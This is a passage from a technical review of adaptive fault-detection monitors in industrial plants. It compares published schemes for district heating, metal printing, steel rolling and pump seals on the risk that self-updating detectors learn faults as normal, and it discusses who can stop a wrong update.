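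## How can monitoring and updating be joined without learning a fault as normal?

An engineer refitting a predictor by hand can inspect the machine first, but software that refits after every alarm may train on data from a failing machine. Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, warn that a fault detector that adapts to unlabelled data can learn faulty samples as normal. The fault then no longer causes large errors, so the detector misses it.

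A monitor that adapts can miss a slow fault, but one that never adapts can keep raising false alarms after a healthy change in conditions. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a residual is more than three standard deviations from its usual level, and a developing fault raises the residual by 0.01 standard deviations per sample. Ignoring noise, a monitor with a fixed usual level raises the alarm after 300 samples. If the monitor instead moves the level 1% of the way towards each new residual, the level comes to lag the residual by 0.01/0.01 = 1 standard deviation, so the monitor never raises the alarm. If the plant then moves to a healthy condition that raises all residuals by five standard deviations, the adapting monitor stops raising alarms after about 50 samples, while the fixed one continues for as long as the condition lasts.

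### One model for each known condition

Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini (2025), in *Learning, fast and slow*, keep an ensemble of neural networks, one for each operating condition. They weight each network in proportion to 1/T², where T² is Hotelling's distance between the current input and that network's training inputs. With two networks whose T² values are 5 and 20, the weights are 80% and 20%.

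A monitor checks the ensemble on each new batch of data:

1. It computes T² for the ensemble's errors. If at least 99.73% of the values are within a control limit, nothing changes.
2. Otherwise, it compares the inputs with those of every known condition.
3. If the inputs match none of them, the scheme collects more data and adds a network for the new condition.
4. If they match a known condition, the process itself must have changed, so the scheme discards the whole ensemble and starts again.

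This is the slow part. The fast part runs all the time, regardless of the monitor's result. It uses a Gaussian process, trained on the ensemble's errors from the last two to four hours, to predict the next error, and adds that prediction to the ensemble's output.

The test used a simulated district heating system with six inputs (the supply temperature and five heat demands) and 17 outputs. The first network learned from a week of data in which each demand was between 100 and 300 kW. On a similar day its fit was 71%, where 100% is perfect. When demand rose to 150–350 kW, the fit dropped to 26%. Both the errors and the inputs went outside their limits, and the scheme added a second network. The table shows the fit over two further days, one in each condition.

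| Model | Fit |
|---|---|
| Network for lower demand | 48.6% |
| Network for higher demand | 42.0% |
| One network trained on both weeks | 42.1% |
| Plain average of the two networks | 54.1% |
| Ensemble weighted by distance | 69.5% |
| Gaussian process alone, recent samples only | 67.8% |
| Weighted ensemble with fast correction | 92.9% |

The single network did worse than one trained on only half its data, so poor training may explain part of its low score. The fast correction brought a large gain, but it needs the true outputs every five minutes, so it would not work for a soft sensor that has to wait for laboratory results.

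The simulation included no faults. If a pipe began to leak under familiar demand, the errors would go outside their limits while the inputs looked normal. Step 4 would then train a new ensemble on data from the leaking network, which would hide the leak from the monitor. The fast correction alone would leave the leak visible, because the monitor tracks the ensemble's uncorrected errors. Many faults produce unfamiliar errors with familiar inputs, so it would be a good idea to call an engineer when this pattern appears.

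A small leak might not exceed the control limit on the errors, which was 188 with one network and 1,027 with two. For 17 normally distributed errors with known variances, the limit would be about 38. Boca de Giuli and colleagues set the limits from the data, which avoids false alarms when errors are far from normal but could let a moderate fault go undetected.

### Watching the gradient of the loss

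A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a machine and takes in its measurements. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a metal printer in which a laser melts material as a nozzle deposits it. The twin forecasts the temperature and depth of the melt pool, and a controller uses the forecasts to set the laser power. To detect concept shift, the monitor tracks the gradient of the prediction loss, which shows how each parameter would have to change to reduce the error.

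For squared error and a predictor f(x) with a parameter w, the gradient for one sample is

g = −2 (y − f(x)) × (rate of change of f(x) with w).

At a fixed input x, the average of y is m(x), so the average gradient is proportional to m(x) − f(x). If the model is correctly specified and well fitted, f(x) equals m(x) at every input. The average gradient is then zero at each x and for any mixture of inputs, so covariate shift cannot change it. If the model has the wrong form, training makes the gradient zero only on average over the reference inputs, with positive values at some inputs cancelling negative values at others. A different mixture of inputs can therefore make the average nonzero.

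In the artificial example, the average gradients are approximately:

| Condition | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 |
| C | 60 | 0 |

The monitor would flag condition B but not condition A, which is harmless. A residual control chart does this too, but the gradient also shows which coefficient is stale. The gradient is largest in condition C, even though the relation has not changed, because the straight-line model does not include the cap.

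Chen and colleagues use a quantile loss, whose average gradient may not be zero even in normal operation. Their monitor therefore compares a moving average of the gradients with the average on reference data, again using T². After an alarm, the system collects 300 new samples and fine-tunes a copy of the model. It freezes the original weights, about 800,000 of them, and learns a simple correction to each layer, with about 7,500 parameters in all. It then collects 50 more samples, and the copy replaces the live model only if its loss is significantly lower. After three failed attempts, the system can stop and call a person.

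The printer was also simulated. Partway through the print, Chen and colleagues gradually replaced 7.3% of the stainless steel's properties with those of another steel. The monitor raised an alarm 239 steps after the change began. The table compares three policies. The temperature errors come from a run without limits on the melt pool's depth, and the violations come from a run with those limits.

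| Update policy | Mean temperature error | Steps above the depth limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 56.5 K | 46% |
| After every step | 43.3 K | 18% |
| After an alarm, with validation | 34.7 K | 15.5% |

In the first run, the monitor raised another alarm at step 4,871, although the material had not changed again. The nozzle had risen, and the updated model had learned from a narrow range of heights. As in condition C, new inputs had exposed an error in the model. The second update also passed validation, so the alarm was useful even though concept shift had not caused it.

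The kind of update affects later monitoring. In 30 runs of a simpler simulated system, the monitor with the small corrections raised false alarms in three runs and missed no changes. Updating all the weights led the monitor to miss the second change in nine runs, and updating only the last layer caused false alarms in 23.

The validation step protects against a poor fit, but not against learning a fault. If condition B were the result of a fault, a refitted model would still have a far lower loss and pass validation easily. The monitor also needs 700 samples to set new limits after each replacement. In one run of the simpler system, the monitor raised an alarm at step 207 and was not ready again until step 1,056. A fault that began while the monitor was collecting those samples would become part of the new reference.

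### Letting the operator judge the change

In *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026) let a person decide whether a change is a failure or a domain shift. Their method is meant for a steel mill where each new product changes the sensor readings much as a failure would.

The method first looks for a change in the inputs, using the distances between neighbouring samples to estimate how far the new data have moved from the reference. A Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart, accumulates these estimates and marks the change. A classifier that separates normal from anomalous samples then adapts to the new data in labelled batches of 50. For each batch, the software plots the Shapley values of the important sensors. The operator checks whether the classifier now uses a sensor in a way that makes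 no physical sense, looks at the raw signals and recent repairs, and decides whether to stop the mill.

The data came from a simulator based on measurements from a real cold-rolling mill. There were 8,000 samples of the main product, followed by 500 each of a second product, the same product with a failing bearing, and two more products. Four standard anomaly detectors trained on the main product tended to flag the new products as well as the failure. The change detector found all four changes within 10 to 50 samples. During the failure, the Shapley values for the current and torque at the damaged stand fell clearly below their levels for the products rolled without the fault.

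An expert from the steel company confirmed the results, but the study does not measure how often operators would decide correctly. An attempt to automate the decision also detected torque changes at two undamaged stands, which were probably false alarms. The labels alone would also have revealed the failure, because about 77% of the samples were anomalous during it, compared with at most 13% for the healthy products. A typical batch of 50 would have contained 39 anomalies instead of six or fewer.

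The operator's decision also comes late, because the classifier adapts while the operator is still studying the plots. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues say their detector is weak on gradual changes, and many real faults develop gradually.

### Adapting to the settings but not the symptoms

An earlier approach restricts what the detector can adapt to. Sun, Ammann and colleagues (2024), in a paper with the same title as Sun and Fink's, divided a pump's variables into operating variables, such as speed and flow, and the pressures and temperatures of its seals, where the faults would show. They trained an autoencoder on one pump and froze it. For each new pump, a small network learned from three months of healthy data to correct the autoencoder's output, using only the operating variables. In operation, this network keeps adjusting to the average and spread of those variables. A leaking seal changes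 the seal readings, which the network does not use to adjust.

The tests covered seven reported seal faults on four real pumps. In the table, a fault counts as detected if the method flagged at least one day in the two weeks before it was reported.

| Method | Faults detected | False-alarm rate, best to worst pump |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3 of 7 | 0–15% |
| Rescaling all features to each new batch | 1 of 7 | 0–3% |
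| Alignment by maximum mean discrepancy | 3 of 7 | 0–5% |
| Adapting only to the running variables | 7 of 7 | 0–7% |

Rescaling to each batch reduced false alarms but missed two faults that the unadapted detector had found, which is consistent with it having treated them as normal. The selective method gave only one day's warning for two of the faults, and Sun and colleagues chose its alarm threshold by hand. It also treats changes in the running variables as healthy. These included shaft power and the pressure rise across the pump, which a worn impeller could alter, so the method might learn such a fault as normal.

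Other detectors are designed to leave suspicious samples out of the update. *CANDI* (2026) selects informative samples for adaptation while preserving what the original detector has learned. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) updates only the alarm threshold, which it sets separately for each operating condition, and ignores large excursions when doing so. A fault that grows slowly enough could still pass through such a filter, as in the moving-level example.

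Updating a model only on normal samples does not reliably improve detection, even when the samples are selected perfectly. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) updated autoencoders using only samples that the benchmark labels as normal, which no operator could do in practice. Detection clearly improved in 90 of the 180 combinations of dataset, optimiser and random seed they tested. The average change per dataset in the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 45.

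A realistic rule, which updated on samples with low anomaly scores, gave a clear gain in only 27 of the 180 cases. Better selection would therefore have helped in 63 more. The updates reduced reconstruction error, as intended, in all the cases Mao and colleagues evaluated, so a falling error does not show that the detector has improved. A network that gets better at reconstructing normal data may also get better at reconstructing faults.

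### Remembering conditions that return

Plants often go back to an earlier product or load, and a monitor that has adapted to the latest condition may have forgotten the earlier one. Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, address this for principal component analysis. When a new condition arrives, their method chooses the new directions P by minimising

(reconstruction error on the new data) + (P − P_old)ᵀ Ω (P − P_old), summed over the directions,

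where Ω is large for the parameters that mattered most in the earlier condition. The method can then discard the old data. Zhang and colleagues later added the same kind of penalty to the slow-feature monitor described earlier.

The method assumes that the conditions are similar, that each is stable, and that the training data from each are normal. If the training data come from a faulty period, the penalty will help preserve the fault. A single model also has to compromise when a coefficient should differ between conditions, as the coefficient of x2 does between the reference condition and condition B.

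The fast-and-slow scheme would not keep a separate model for each of these two conditions either. Because the inputs in condition B look familiar, the scheme would discard the old network and have to train again when the plant returned to its earlier condition. An engineer who archived the old network could test it on a few new labels before deciding whether to retrain.

### Who can stop a wrong update?

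| Scheme | What triggers an update | What remains for a returning condition | Who or what can stop a wrong update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boca de Giuli and colleagues | Errors outside their limits; the fast correction updates at every step | One network per condition, unless the scheme discards them all | Nobody |
| Chen and colleagues | A change in the average gradient | The original weights, but no library of past corrections | A test of the new model's loss; a person after three failures |
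| Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues | A change in the inputs | Data from the main product | The operator, after adaptation has begun |
| Sun and colleagues | Every new batch | The frozen autoencoder | Nobody, but seal readings cannot influence the update |
| Zhang and colleagues | The arrival of a new condition | One model that retains important earlier directions | Whoever checks that the training data are normal |

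Of these five schemes, only the pump detector has results reported here on real faults that developed while operating conditions changed. It is also the only one designed to keep a fault's expected symptoms out of the update, which requires engineers to know in advance where those symptoms will appear.

A plant could add a simpler safeguard to any of the schemes by keeping the original reference and limiting how far an update may move from it without approval. Suppose the monitor in the example at the start of this section needed approval to move its usual level by more than three standard deviations. The slow fault would trigger a request for approval after about 400 samples, and the healthy change of condition would trigger one after about 90. The monitor could not distinguish the two cases, but an operator with the production schedule and the maintenance log often could.
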